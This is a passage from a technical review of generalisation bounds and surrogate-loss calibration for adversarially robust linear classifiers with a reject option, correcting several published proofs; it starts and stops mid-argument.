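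Since $s$ is negative only half the time, this argument gives $\varepsilon WD^{1/q}/(2\sqrt n)$, half the published term. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) prove the halved version in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*. They also show that the lower bound holds with $k = 1/(2\sqrt2)$, or about 0.35, which is close to the upper bound's constant of $1/2$.

The lower bound follows from the fact that reversing all the signs does not change the complexity. Averaging the original and reversed expressions cancels either the attack's contribution, which leaves at least $\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)$, or the data's, which leaves at least the attack term.

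The proof by Yin and colleagues treats an upper bound as an equality. They replace $\|w\|_1$ with a sum that equals it only when each weight has the same sign as the matching coordinate of the signed data, and then maximise over all weights. With one example ($x = 1$, $y = +1$), a single weight between −1 and 1, and $\varepsilon = 2$, their formula gives 2, but the complexity is 1.5. The upper bound in their theorem still holds because the error makes the formula's value too large, but the lower bound needs the proof by Awasthi and colleagues.

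A lower bound on complexity does not show that robust learning needs more data for every distribution. Yin and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal that the VC dimension of linear classifiers, another measure of complexity, is no larger under attack. But they also cite a 2018 example by Schmidt and colleagues in which robust learning does need more data. To separate two spherical Gaussian clouds in $D$ dimensions, an ordinary learner needs a constant number of examples, while a robust one needs on the order of $\sqrt D$.

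### How large the attack term is

MNIST has $D = 784$ pixels per image and $n = 60{,}000$ training images. The table gives the attack term $\varepsilon WD^{1/q}/\sqrt n$ for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $W = 1$, and the sample size at which it would fall to 0.01. The sharper constant would halve the terms and divide the sample sizes by 4.

| Limit on the weights | $D^{1/q}$ | Attack term | Examples needed for 0.01 |
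|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ (sum of absolute weights) | 1 | 0.0004 | 100 |
| $p = 2$ (Euclidean length) | 28 | 0.011 | 78,400 |
| $p = \infty$ (largest weight) | 784 | 0.32 | about 61 million |

The same $W$ describes classes of very different sizes for different $p$, so $p = 1$ is a less obvious choice than it first appears. With $W = 1$, the class for $p = 1$ limits the sum of the absolute weights to 1, whereas the class for $p = \infty$ allows all 784 weights to have size 1.

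A fairer comparison is to fix a classifier and make $W$ just large enough to include it. If all 784 weights have size $t$, the smallest such $W$ is $784t$ for $p = 1$, $28t$ for $p = 2$ and $t$ for $p = \infty$. Multiplying by $D^{1/q}$ gives $784t$ in each case, so the three attack terms are equal. If the classifier uses only one pixel, with a weight of size $t$, then $W = t$ in all three cases and the attack terms differ by the factors in the table.

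On this comparison, the attack term for $p = 1$ is never the largest, but the ordinary complexity for $p = 1$ can be. For pixel values between 0 and 1, a standard bound that Awasthi and colleagues quote for $p = 1$ is $W\sqrt{2\log(2D)/n}$, or $3.84\,W/\sqrt n$ here. If all weights have size $t$, this bound is about $3{,}007t/\sqrt n$, while the bound for $p = 2$ is at most $784t/\sqrt n$. Limiting the sum of absolute weights is therefore better if a few features carry most of the information, while limiting Euclidean length may be better if many features matter a little.

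A small $W$ also raises the training loss. With $W = 1$, $p = 1$ and pixel values between 0 and 1, no score can exceed 1 in absolute value. At $c = 0.2$ with the calibrated constants, the maximum hinge loss is zero only if $yf \ge 2.6$. When $yf \le 1$, its minimum is 0.32, at $r = -0.36$. The bound therefore cannot fall below 0.32 however many examples there are, while rejecting every example gives a loss of only $c = 0.2$.

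Yin and colleagues tested how input dimension affects generalisation, using linear classifiers trained on 1,000 MNIST images. They shrank each image to 196 pixels and enlarged it to 3,136, keeping its Euclidean norm the same. The gap between training and test error under attack grew with the number of pixels. In a separate test, an L1 penalty on the weights reduced the gap.

The enlarged images are a less independent test of dimension than they seem. Each pixel of value $z$ became four pixels of value $z/2$, and the attacker could still change each one by $\varepsilon$. Averaging a classifier's weights within each block of four leaves its scores on unperturbed images unchanged and never helps the attacker. For such weights, attacking the enlarged image with radius $\varepsilon$ is equivalent to attacking the original with radius $2\varepsilon$. The experiment confirms that the gap grows with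 the ratio of $\varepsilon\sqrt D$ to the length of the input. In ordinary high-resolution images the pixels are not dimmer, so the length also grows with $\sqrt D$ and the ratio need not rise.

### The theorem as Kato and colleagues print it

With a rejector, there are two worst-case scores to control. Kato and colleagues use the separate-attack loss, in which the attacker maximises the label term and the rejection term independently. They allow any increasing convex functions in place of the two hinges, provided that neither is steeper than $L$. For the hinge, $L = 1$. In the notation used here, their theorem is

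$$\tilde R \;\le\; \tilde R_n + \frac{aL}{2}\,\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal G) + bcL\,\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F) + \frac{2\varepsilon WD^{1/q}}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\tilde R$ and $\tilde R_n$ are the true risk and the training risk under the separate-attack loss. The class $\mathcal G$ contains the functions $\langle v - yw, x\rangle$ with $\|v - yw\|_p \le W$.

Their proof starts by truncating the loss at 1, since the standard bound needs bounded losses. It then splits the complexity into one part for the label term and one for the rejection term. Talagrand's contraction lemma removes the two outer functions, because applying a function of slope at most $L$ to every member of a class multiplies the complexity by at most $L$. This gives the factors $aL/2$ and $bcL$. Finally, the theorem of Yin and colleagues adds an attack term to each part.

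Checking each step against the printed result shows the following problems.

The proof bounds the truncated risk, but the theorem has the untruncated risk on its left-hand side, and the bound can fail for that risk. Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional and all have label +1, and that one in a million is $-M$ while the rest are 1. A sample of 1,000 contains no $-M$ with probability 99.9%, and then nothing on the right-hand side depends on $M$. For the pair $w = 1$, $v = 0.5$, the label term at $-M$ is at least $1 + aM/4$, so the true surrogate risk grows without limit as $M$ increases.

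The printed theorem omits the factor of 2 by which the standard bound multiplies the complexity. Including it would change $aL/2$ and $bcL$ to $aL$ and $2bcL$. Cortes and colleagues include the factor in their bound for the maximum hinge without an attacker, where the coefficients are $a$ for the classifiers and $a + 2bc$ for the rejectors.

The proof adds the attack terms inside the contraction step, so the factors $aL/2$ and $bcL$ should multiply them too. Rescaling shows that the printed attack term cannot be right. Dividing all the weights by 10 and multiplying $a$ and $b$ by 10 leaves every loss and the first two complexity terms unchanged, but reduces the printed attack term to a tenth of its value. Repeating the rescaling would shrink that term towards zero.

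**The two labels.** The vector $v - yw$ is $v - w$ for positive examples and $v + w$ for negative ones. The proof maximises as if there were one vector for the whole sample. In fact the two can vary independently, so the class can fit the signs of the positive examples and of the negative examples separately. The true complexity of $\mathcal G$ is

$$\frac Wn\Bigl(\mathbb E\Bigl\|\sum_{y_i=+1}\sigma_ix_i\Bigr\|_q + \mathbb E\Bigl\|\sum_{y_i=-1}\sigma_ix_i\Bigr\|_q\Bigr),$$

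which is between one and two times the single-vector value. If all inputs equal 1 and the labels are evenly split, the ratio is about 1.41.

The theorem also has two smaller problems. It uses the complexity on the sample, but its last term comes from the version of the standard bound that uses the average complexity. It also repeats the earlier slip of putting the classifier's weights in the rejection term.

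### A corrected bound

The following derivation avoids these problems by bounding the norms of the two weight vectors separately, with $\|w\|_p \le W$ and $\|v\|_p \le V$. Let $\mathcal F_W$ and $\mathcal F_V$ be the corresponding classes of linear functions, and let $\tilde L_i$ be the separate-attack loss on example $i$.

The adversarial reject-option loss is never more than 1 or the surrogate, so it is at most the truncated surrogate $\min\{\tilde L, 1\}$, to which the standard bound applies. Truncation has slope at most 1, so by the contraction lemma it does not raise the complexity. The surrogate is a sum, so its complexity is at most the sum of its terms' complexities. Applying the lemma again to each term leaves only the complexities of two classes of worst-case scores.

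For the rejection term, the worst-case score is $-\langle v, x\rangle + \varepsilon\|v\|_1$. The argument for ordinary classifiers gives a complexity of at most

$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F_V) + \frac{\varepsilon VD^{1/q}}{2\sqrt n}.$$

For the label term, the worst-case score is $\langle v - yw, x\rangle + \varepsilon\|v - yw\|_1$. Its first part contributes $\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F_V) + \mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F_W)$, because $\sigma_iy_i$ is as random as $\sigma_i$. In the second part, the norm takes one value on the $n_+$ positive examples and another on the $n_-$ negative ones, and neither value exceeds $(V+W)D^{1/q}$. Treating the two groups separately gives at most

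$$\varepsilon(V+W)D^{1/q}\,\frac{\sqrt{n_+}+\sqrt{n_-}}{2n} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon(V+W)D^{1/q}}{\sqrt{2n}} .$$

Multiplying the label part by $2\cdot aL/2$ and the rejection part by $2\cdot bcL$ gives the result. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every pair within the limits has an adversarial reject-option risk of at most

$$\begin{aligned}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min\{\tilde L_i, 1\} &+ aL\,\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F_W) + (a+2bc)L\,\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F_V)\\ &+ \frac{\varepsilon LD^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\Bigl(\frac{a(V+W)}{\sqrt2} + bcV\Bigr) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}} .\end{aligned}$$

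At $\varepsilon = 0$ and $L = 1$, the complexity terms have the same coefficients as those of Cortes and colleagues. The bound also passes the change-of-units check.

The same bound holds for the maximum hinge, which is the loss that Kato and colleagues actually minimise. Its worst case is the larger of the two worst-case hinge terms instead of their sum. For any two classes $\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal B$, one can write

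$$\max\{A, B\} = \tfrac12\bigl(A + B + |A - B|\bigr).$$

The absolute value is 1-Lipschitz, and negating every function in a class does not change the class's complexity. The complexity of the maximum is therefore at most $\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal A) + \mathfrak R_S(\mathcal B)$, the same bound as for the sum. So $\tilde L_i$ can be the worst-case maximum hinge, with $L = 1$ and the other terms unchanged.

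This argument also fills a gap in the proof by Cortes and colleagues, although their constants are correct. They observe that the maximum is no larger than the sum and then bound the complexity of the sum. This doesn't bound the complexity of the maximum, because a smaller loss can have a larger complexity. For example, the constant function 1 has complexity 0, but the class of all functions between 0 and 1 has complexity 1/2 on a sample of distinct inputs, even though none of these functions exceeds 1.

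This example uses $p = 2$, $V = W = 1$, inputs of length at most 10, $c = 0.2$, the calibrated constants $a = 1$ and $b = 5/3$, MNIST's $n$ and $D$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The ordinary complexity terms add 0.109, the last term adds 0.017 and the attack adds only 0.020, so the true risk is at most 0.146 above the average truncated surrogate on the training set. That average would have to be below 0.054 to certify a risk below 0.2.

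### Conditions for using the bound

The limits $V$ and $W$ must be fixed before seeing the data, but the training problem of Kato and colleagues penalises large weights instead of limiting them. One can handle this by applying the bound to a list of limits, such as $1, 2, 4, \ldots$, and dividing $\delta$ among them. Cortes and colleagues make a similar adjustment for the scale $\rho'$ of the two scores, which adds a term of order $\sqrt{\log\log(1/\rho')/n}$.

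That training problem penalises the Euclidean length of the weights, which corresponds to $p = 2$ and the factor $\sqrt D$. Penalising $\|w\|_1$ and $\|v\|_1$ instead would remove this factor from the attack term and keep the problem convex.

The factor matters even more with the kernel features used in the experiments. If there is one feature $k(x, z_j)$ for every training input, then $D = n$. For $p = 2$, the quantity $\varepsilon W\sqrt D/\sqrt n$ then equals $\varepsilon W$, which doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The standard bound also assumes that the class is chosen without looking at the sample, which is not true if the training inputs define the features.

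### What a low value guarantees

The bound gives an upper limit on the true adversarial reject-option risk in terms of the surrogate's training value. It does not limit the gap between the true and training values of the adversarial reject-option loss. Cortes and colleagues bound the corresponding gap when there is no attacker, using the complexities of the yes/no decisions that the two functions make.

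The bound does not measure how far a classifier's risk is from that of the best possible reject-option classifier. A classifier with a certified risk of 0.15 might be nearly optimal or far worse than another, depending on the data. Comparing it with the best requires calibration or a similar property.

The surrogate limits how low the certified risk can go. Even with unlimited data and no attacker, the smallest expected maximum hinge is $3 - 2c$ times the risk of Chow's rule. At $c = 0.2$ this factor is 2.6, so without truncation the bound can be below 0.2 only if Chow's rule has a risk below 0.077.

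Truncating the training losses lowers the bound, but at $c = 0.2$ the bound still cannot show that rejection helps on unperturbed data. At a given input, let $q \le 1/2$ be the probability that the more likely label is wrong. If the surrogate reaches 1 for either label, the expected truncated loss is at least $q$. If it reaches 1 for neither, truncation changes nothing and the expected loss is at least $2.6\min\{q, 0.2\}$, which is also at least $q$. So whenever the bound holds, its value is at least the error rate of the best ordinary classifier on unperturbed data. The bound could still certify an improvement under attack, because an ordinary classifier's robust error may be much higher.

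For single-score rejection, a non-convex loss gives a more useful certificate after training, when nobody has to minimise it. Let $m$ be the lowest margin, $y\langle w, x\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Choose a width $\tau$ between 0 and $2\rho$, and let $\psi(m)$ be 1 up to $-\rho$, fall in a straight line to $c$ at $-\rho+\tau$, stay at $c$ until $\rho$, and fall to 0 at $\rho+\tau$. This is never below the adversarial reject-option loss, and its slope is at most $(1-c)/\tau$. The argument for ordinary classifiers then bounds the risk by

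$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\psi(m_i) + \frac{2(1-c)}{\tau}\Bigl(\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F_W) + \frac{\varepsilon WD^{1/q}}{2\sqrt n}\Bigr) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

for $\rho$ and $\tau$ fixed in advance. A safely rejected training example now contributes exactly $c$. With the numbers of the illustration and $\tau = 1$, the terms after the average add up to 0.091.

### Sharper and newer bounds

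The sharpest of these results for robust linear classifiers is that of Awasthi and colleagues. Besides halving the attack term, they extend it to attacks limited in any norm $\ell_s$ with $s \ge 1$:

$$\frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt n}\,\max\bigl\{1,\ D^{\,1-1/s-1/p}\bigr\}.$$

The dimension drops out whenever $1/s + 1/p \ge 1$, so a Euclidean attack ($s = 2$) adds no factor of $D$ if the weights have limited Euclidean length. This does not make high-dimensional inputs safer. In the MNIST example, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 2.8, and for $p = 2$ the formula gives the same term, 0.006, for a coordinate-wise attack of radius 0.1 and a Euclidean attack of radius 2.8. Awasthi and colleagues also tighten the bound on the ordinary complexity $\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)$ for $p$ strictly between 1 and 2, and this improvement would carry over directly to the corrected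 bound above.

In the multiclass margin bound of Yin and colleagues, the attack term grows in proportion to $K^{3/2}$, where $K$ is the number of classes. For ten classes, this factor is about 32.

More recent work covers other kinds of model. *On the Generalization of Adversarially Trained Quantum Classifiers* (2025) bounds the adversarial complexity of multi-class quantum classifiers under an ordinary margin loss. *Does Order Matter* studies regression with functions whose slope is at most a given constant. The highest and lowest values that an attacker can produce are themselves functions with the same slope limit. The worst-case squared loss is therefore the larger of two ordinary losses from the class, so the ordinary complexity controls the robust one. Linear classifiers do not have this property, because the attack adds an offset $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ that the class does not contain.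 This offset produces the attack term in the bound.

None of these bounds includes a reject option. The result of Cortes and colleagues includes one but no attacker. Of the published bounds discussed here, only the theorem of Kato and colleagues includes both a reject option and an attacker.

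## Whether minimising the surrogate gives the right classifier

The generalisation bound does not establish whether a small surrogate risk leads to a classifier close to the best one. Calibration tests whether it does, one input at a time. Without a reject option, no convex loss is calibrated for robust linear classification. Shah and colleagues extended the analysis to single-score rejection and correctly concluded the same about convex losses, but their general test for calibration contradicts Chow's rule.

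### A formal definition

Take linear classifiers $f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle$ with $\|w\|_2 = 1$, and inputs of Euclidean length at most 1. At an input $x$, the score $t = f(x)$ can then take any value between $-\|x\|$ and $\|x\|$. The conditional risk of a margin loss $\phi$ is its expected value at that input:

$$C_\phi(t, \eta) = \eta\,\phi(t) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-t).$$

Write $C_\phi^*(\eta, x)$ for the smallest conditional risk among the available scores. A surrogate $\phi$ is calibrated to a target loss $\ell$ if, for every $x$, every $\eta$ and every tolerance $\theta > 0$, there is a $\theta' > 0$ such that all available scores satisfy

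$$C_\phi(t,\eta) < C_\phi^*(\eta,x) + \theta' \;\Longrightarrow\; C_\ell(t,\eta) < C_\ell^*(\eta,x) + \theta .$$

Calibration is uniform if $\theta'$ depends only on $\theta$. A bound on the excess risk that holds for every distribution requires the uniform version.

In practice, one checks that the surrogate risk of every score that is wrong for the target exceeds the surrogate's minimum by at least some fixed positive margin.

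*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) originally defined calibration differently, comparing each score with the smallest risk over all inputs instead of the smallest risk at $x$. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) calls this pseudo-calibration and points out that a calibrated loss can fail it. Pseudo-calibration amounts to testing calibration only at inputs of length 1, where every score from −1 to 1 is available. Bao and colleagues then rewrote their paper with the correct definition. Their main results held with minor changes, but they withdrew a claim that calibration always implies consistency.

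### Convex losses without a reject option

A Euclidean attack of radius $\varepsilon$ can lower the margin of a unit-norm linear classifier by up to $\varepsilon$, so the robust zero-one loss is $\mathbf{1}\{yf(x) \le \varepsilon\}$. A score $t = f(x)$ with $|t| \le \varepsilon$ has loss 1 for either label, because the attacker can move it to zero or past it. A score above $\varepsilon$ has expected loss $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the probability that $y = 1$ given $x$.

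At $\eta = 1/2$, scores near zero have an expected loss of 1 and all others have an expected loss of 1/2. A calibrated surrogate must therefore penalise scores near zero, but a convex margin loss $\phi$ cannot, because $\phi(t) + \phi(-t)$ is convex and symmetric, so it has a minimum at $t = 0$. Bao and colleagues use this argument to prove that no convex margin loss is calibrated in this setting. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) extends the result to several other families of functions, including neural networks. It also covers surrogates that take the worst case of a convex loss over the allowed perturbations, as adversarial training does.

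In an extreme example from Frank, both classes are uniform on the same ball of radius $\varepsilon$, and the score is $1/k$ everywhere except at the centre, where it is $-1/k$. As $k$ grows, the worst-case risk of a convex surrogate approaches its minimum. But an attacker can move any input to the centre or away from it, so the robust error is 1, whereas a classifier that gives every input the same label has an error of 1/2.

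Some non-convex losses avoid the problem. Bao and colleagues consider bounded, continuous, non-increasing losses with $\phi(-t) > \phi(t)$ for $\varepsilon < t \le 1$ and a quasi-concave conditional risk. Quasi-concave means that the risk between two scores is never below the smaller of the risks at those scores. Such a loss is calibrated exactly when

$$\phi(\varepsilon) + \phi(-\varepsilon) > \phi(t) + \phi(-t) \qquad\text{for all } \varepsilon < t \le 1.$$

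The sigmoid $1/(1+e^{t})$ satisfies this after any shift to the right. The ramp, which falls linearly from 1 at $t=-1$ to 0 at $t=1$, satisfies it after a shift between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$.

### When a convex loss still works

The failure depends on inputs with $\eta$ near 1/2. Massart's noise condition excludes them by requiring $|2\eta - 1| \ge \xi$ for some $\xi > 0$. Bao and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the hinge loss is calibrated for any $\xi$ and the logistic loss is calibrated for $\xi > \tanh(\varepsilon/2)$. The hinge loss is linear for scores from −1 to 1, so the largest available score minimises its expected value whenever $\eta > 1/2$. The expected logistic loss has its minimum at $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, which exceeds $\varepsilon$ only if $\eta$ is far enough above 1/2 (above 0.525 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$).

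Even this condition is sometimes unnecessary. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, identify models in which convex surrogates and the robust error have the same minimisers among linear classifiers. For example, suppose two equally common Gaussian classes have means $m$ and $-m$ and the same spherical covariance. For a unit-norm $w$, the margin is Gaussian with mean $\langle w, m\rangle$ and a variance that does not depend on $w$. Increasing $\langle w, m\rangle$ lowers both the robust error and the expected value of any decreasing loss, so both are smallest when $w$ points along $m$.

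This does not contradict the negative theorem. Calibration must hold for every distribution and is checked at each input separately, whereas here the same weight vector must be used for all inputs from one particular distribution. The surrogate would allow fragile scores near the midpoint between the classes, but any linear classifier must give some inputs such scores.

The simulations of Bao and colleagues partly fit this picture. On Gaussian data of this kind, the hinge came close to the best robust error, although the data violate Massart's condition. After they flipped the positive labels in a strip next to the boundary, the hinge placed 10.4% of points within 0.1 of its decision boundary, against 1.2% for the ramp. The logistic loss failed on the first data set too, but incomplete training is a more likely cause than the loss itself. By the argument above, the minimiser of the logistic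 loss also points along $m$, and symmetry and convexity put the best offset at zero.

The results on MNIST show no consistent advantage for the calibrated losses. The sigmoid, which is calibrated, had a higher robust error than the hinge on seven of nine pairs of digits, for example 0.340 against 0.233 on 0 versus 5. The ramp did slightly better than the hinge overall, but its shift was 0.5 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, outside the corrected range of 0.9 to 1.1. For inputs of length 0.5 or less, this ramp is a straight line over all the available scores, so at $\eta = 1/2$ it does not penalise fragile scores. Clean digit images seldom have $\eta$ near 1/2, which may be why calibration mattered so little.

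### From calibration to a rate

Calibration alone does not say how small the surrogate's excess risk has to be. Frank's bounds of 2025 address this for ordinary robust classification when $f$ can be any measurable function, and she describes them as the first for the risks most commonly used in adversarial training. They depend on $\eta^*$, the probability of the label +1 after an optimal attack has moved the data. If $|2\eta^* - 1| \ge \xi$ almost everywhere, then

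$$\text{excess robust error} \;\le\; \frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\phi(0) - C_\phi^*\bigl(\tfrac{1-\xi}{2}\bigr)}\;\times\;\text{excess adversarial surrogate risk},$$

where $C_\phi^*(\eta)$ is the smallest conditional risk over all scores. For the hinge, $C_\phi^*(\eta) = 2\min\{\eta, 1-\eta\}$, so the denominator is $\xi$ and the constant is about $2.6/\xi$. In one of Frank's examples, $\eta$ is 1/4 on one interval and 3/4 on another, and the gap between the intervals is at least $2\varepsilon$. There $\xi = 1/2$ and the constant is 5.2. If some classifier has zero robust error, the constant falls to $1/\phi(0)$, which is 1 for the hinge.

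Data with low noise can become noisy under attack. Suppose two equally common points with opposite labels are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Their labels are certain, so $\eta$ is 0 or 1, but an attacker can move both to the midpoint, where $\eta^* = 1/2$.

Frank also proves a bound that allows $\eta^*$ to be arbitrarily close to 1/2, provided the optimal robust classifier is essentially unique. It covers convex losses but is much weaker. For example, suppose two equally common one-dimensional Gaussian classes have unit variance and means 1.4 apart, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The optimal attack reduces the distance between the means to 1.0, and the probability that $|\eta^* - 1/2| \le z$ is about $2.8z$ for small $z$. For the hinge loss, Frank's formula then guarantees only that an excess surrogate risk of 0.0001 implies an excess robust error below about 0.29. She suspects that some of the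 constants are artefacts of the proof, and it is an open problem whether the bounds are the best possible. None of them includes a reject option.

### The conditional risk with a reject option

Shah and colleagues use the same unit-norm linear classifiers and reject when $|f(x)| \le \rho$. The attack again lowers the margin by $\varepsilon$, so the adversarial reject-option loss is the ordinary one shifted to the right by $\varepsilon$:

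$$(1-c)\,\mathbf{1}\{yf(x) < -\rho+\varepsilon\} + c\,\mathbf{1}\{yf(x) \le \rho+\varepsilon\}.$$

If $\varepsilon < \rho$ and $\rho + \varepsilon < 1$, the conditional risk takes five values, shown here with examples for $c = 0.2$.

| Score $t$ | Loss if $y=+1$ | Loss if $y=-1$ | Conditional risk | $\eta = 0.6$ | $\eta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t < -\rho-\varepsilon$ | 1 | 0 | $\eta$ | 0.60 | 0.90 |
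| $-\rho-\varepsilon \le t < -\rho+\varepsilon$ | 1 | $c$ | $\eta + (1-\eta)c$ | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| $-\rho+\varepsilon \le t \le \rho-\varepsilon$ | $c$ | $c$ | $c$ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $\rho-\varepsilon < t \le \rho+\varepsilon$ | $c$ | 1 | $\eta c + 1-\eta$ | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| $t > \rho+\varepsilon$ | 0 | 1 | $1-\eta$ | 0.40 | 0.10 |

In the second and fourth rows, the attacker decides whether the classifier answers. If the score is in the fourth row and the example is positive, the attacker lowers the score to force a rejection. If the example is negative, the attacker raises the score to make the classifier give the wrong label. A score in either of these fragile bands is never better than rejecting.

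For an input longer than $\rho+\varepsilon$, all five rows are available, and the smallest risk is $\min\{\eta, 1-\eta, c\}$. Chow's rule is therefore still optimal, provided the score is far enough from $\pm\rho$ that the attacker cannot change the decision.

### A test that contradicts Chow's rule

Theorem 10 of Shah and colleagues states that a margin loss is calibrated if and only if it meets two conditions. At $\eta = 1/2$, the surrogate's risk at scores above $\rho-\varepsilon$ must stay strictly above its minimum. The other condition applies to every $\eta$ above 1/2:

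$$\inf_{-\|x\|\le t\le\rho+\varepsilon} C_\phi(t,\eta) \;>\; \inf_{|t|\le\|x\|} C_\phi(t,\eta).$$

This condition forces the best surrogate score beyond $\rho+\varepsilon$, so the classifier must answer +1 whenever that label is even slightly more likely. At $c = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.6$, the expected loss is 0.4 for answering and 0.2 for rejecting. Chow's rule therefore rejects, but a surrogate that satisfies the condition makes the classifier wrongly answer +1.

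No continuous loss can satisfy both conditions anyway. The conditional risk can be written as

$$C_\phi(t,\eta) = C_\phi(t,\tfrac12) + \bigl(\eta-\tfrac12\bigr)\bigl(\phi(t)-\phi(-t)\bigr).$$

Suppose that at $\eta = 1/2$ the rejecting scores have lower surrogate risk than all others by some gap. A continuous loss is bounded on $[-1,1]$, so when $\eta$ is just above 1/2 the second term is too small to close the gap, and the best score stays in the rejection interval. Shah and colleagues call the required change in the minimiser a "minima jump", and they report having to readjust a slope parameter as $\eta$ approaches 1/2. The calculation rules out their claim that a single value works for every $\eta$ above 1/2.

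The error comes from one line of the proof. For each $\theta$, the proof has to list the scores whose target risk exceeds the minimum by at least $\theta$. When $\eta$ is between 1/2 and $1-c$, rejecting is optimal and has an excess of 0, while scores above $\rho+\varepsilon$ have an excess of $1-\eta-c$. An earlier lemma in the paper gives both values correctly. But for $\theta \le 1-\eta-c$, the proof lists the rejection interval $-\rho+\varepsilon \le t \le \rho-\varepsilon$ instead of the scores above $\rho+\varepsilon$, so it penalises the right decision and not the wrong one. Shah and colleagues still claim a "complete characterization" in the abstract published in the 2025 conference proceedings.

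With the intervals corrected, the test for inputs longer than $\rho+\varepsilon$ and $\eta \ge 1/2$ is as follows (the case $\eta < 1/2$ is its mirror image):

- For $\eta < 1-c$, the surrogate's risk must stay strictly above its minimum at all scores with $|t| > \rho-\varepsilon$.
- For $\eta > 1-c$, it must do so at all scores $t \le \rho+\varepsilon$.
- At $\eta = 1-c$, rejecting and answering +1 are equally good, so it must do so only at the other scores.

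### Inputs near the origin

If $\|x\| \le \rho+\varepsilon$, an adversary can also force a rejection whichever available score the input receives. Rejecting is then optimal for every $\eta$ below 1, however certain the label. Shah and colleagues use $\min\{\eta, 1-\eta, c\}$ as the smallest risk at every input, which is too low for these inputs.

As a result, no continuous margin loss is calibrated at all inputs. To see why, fix an $\eta$ between $1-c$ and 1, and let $m$ be the surrogate's smallest risk among the rejecting scores. At an input of length $\rho+\varepsilon$, rejecting is right, so calibration requires the surrogate's risk at the score $\rho+\varepsilon$ to be above $m$. At any longer input, answering is right, so calibration requires some score above $\rho+\varepsilon$ to have a risk below $m$. As the length shrinks towards $\rho+\varepsilon$, these scores approach $\rho+\varepsilon$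 too. By continuity, the risk at $\rho+\varepsilon$ is then at most $m$, a contradiction.

The conflict arises only between inputs just below and just above one length, and a loss can still be calibrated at all inputs that exceed this length by some margin. Pseudo-calibration avoids the conflict because it considers only inputs of length 1.

### Why convex losses still fail

Convex losses fail even at inputs of length 1. Shah and colleagues state this for differentiable convex losses, but derive it from the faulty condition. A correct argument uses the point $\eta = 1-c$, where Chow's rule switches from rejecting to answering.

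If a convex loss were calibrated, the scores that minimise its expected value would lie in the rejection interval for $\eta$ just below $1-c$ and beyond $\rho+\varepsilon$ for $\eta$ just above it. Letting $\eta$ approach $1-c$ from both sides then gives two minimisers at $\eta=1-c$, one at most $\rho-\varepsilon$ and the other at least $\rho+\varepsilon$. The minimisers of a convex function form an interval, so every score between these two is also a minimiser, including those in the fragile band, where the target risk is $c(2-c)$ instead of $c$. The loss is therefore not calibrated, whether or not it is differentiable.

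For example, with $c = 0.2$, $\rho = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.8$, the conditional risk of the squared loss $(1-z)^2$ is smallest at $t = 2\eta - 1 = 0.6$, inside the fragile band from 0.3 to 0.7. The target risk there is $0.8\times0.2 + 0.2 = 0.36$, while rejecting and answering safely would each have a risk of 0.2. The minimiser of the squared loss lies in this band whenever $0.65 < \eta \le 0.85$.

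The published proof also contains a sign error, which leads to the false conclusion that a differentiable convex loss cannot have a minimiser strictly between $\rho+\varepsilon$ and $\|x\|$ when $\eta > 1/2$. With $\eta = 0.9$, for example, the squared loss has one at 0.8. The proof multiplies a derivative by $\eta/(1-\eta)$, which is greater than 1, and treats the product as larger. But the derivative of a decreasing loss is negative, so the product is smaller.

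The failure can be limited to one value of $\eta$ on each side of 1/2. At an input of length 1, the generalised hinge of Bartlett and Wegkamp has its minimum at −1, 0 or +1, as Chow's rule requires, unless $\eta$ equals $c$ or $1-c$. If $\eta$ is always at least $\xi$ away from both values, the loss is uniformly calibrated at these inputs. Bao and colleagues have a similar result under Massart's condition, which excludes values of $\eta$ around 1/2 instead.

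The guarantee weakens as $\xi$ shrinks. When $1-\eta = c+\xi$, a score just above $\rho-\varepsilon$ has an excess target risk of $(c+\xi)(1-c)$ but an excess surrogate risk of only $(\rho-\varepsilon)\xi/c$. In the example, the ratio of target to surrogate excess risk is 2.7 at $\xi = 0.05$ and 11.2 at $\xi = 0.01$. Without an attacker, the fragile band disappears and the ratio stays bounded for every $\eta$.

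Shah and colleagues also prove that a loss with a quasi-concave conditional risk is never calibrated here. The proof uses only the condition at $\eta = 1/2$, which is correct. The conditional risk is symmetric there, and a symmetric quasi-concave function never increases as the score moves away from zero. The largest available score therefore has a conditional risk no higher than that of a zero score, even though the classifier should reject. The shifted ramp and sigmoid losses that work without a reject option fail for this reason. They were designed to push the scores of uncertain inputs away from zero, but single-score rejection requires those scores to be near zero.

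### Losses with two steps

The target loss has two steps, and Shah and colleagues propose two surrogates with the same shape. Let $z = yf(x)$, let $\mu > 0$ control the slope and let $\beta \ge 0$ be a shift to the right. The shifted double sigmoid loss is

$$2c\,\sigma(z-\beta-\rho) + 2(1-c)\,\sigma(z-\beta+\rho), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\mu a}}.$$

The shifted double ramp loss is

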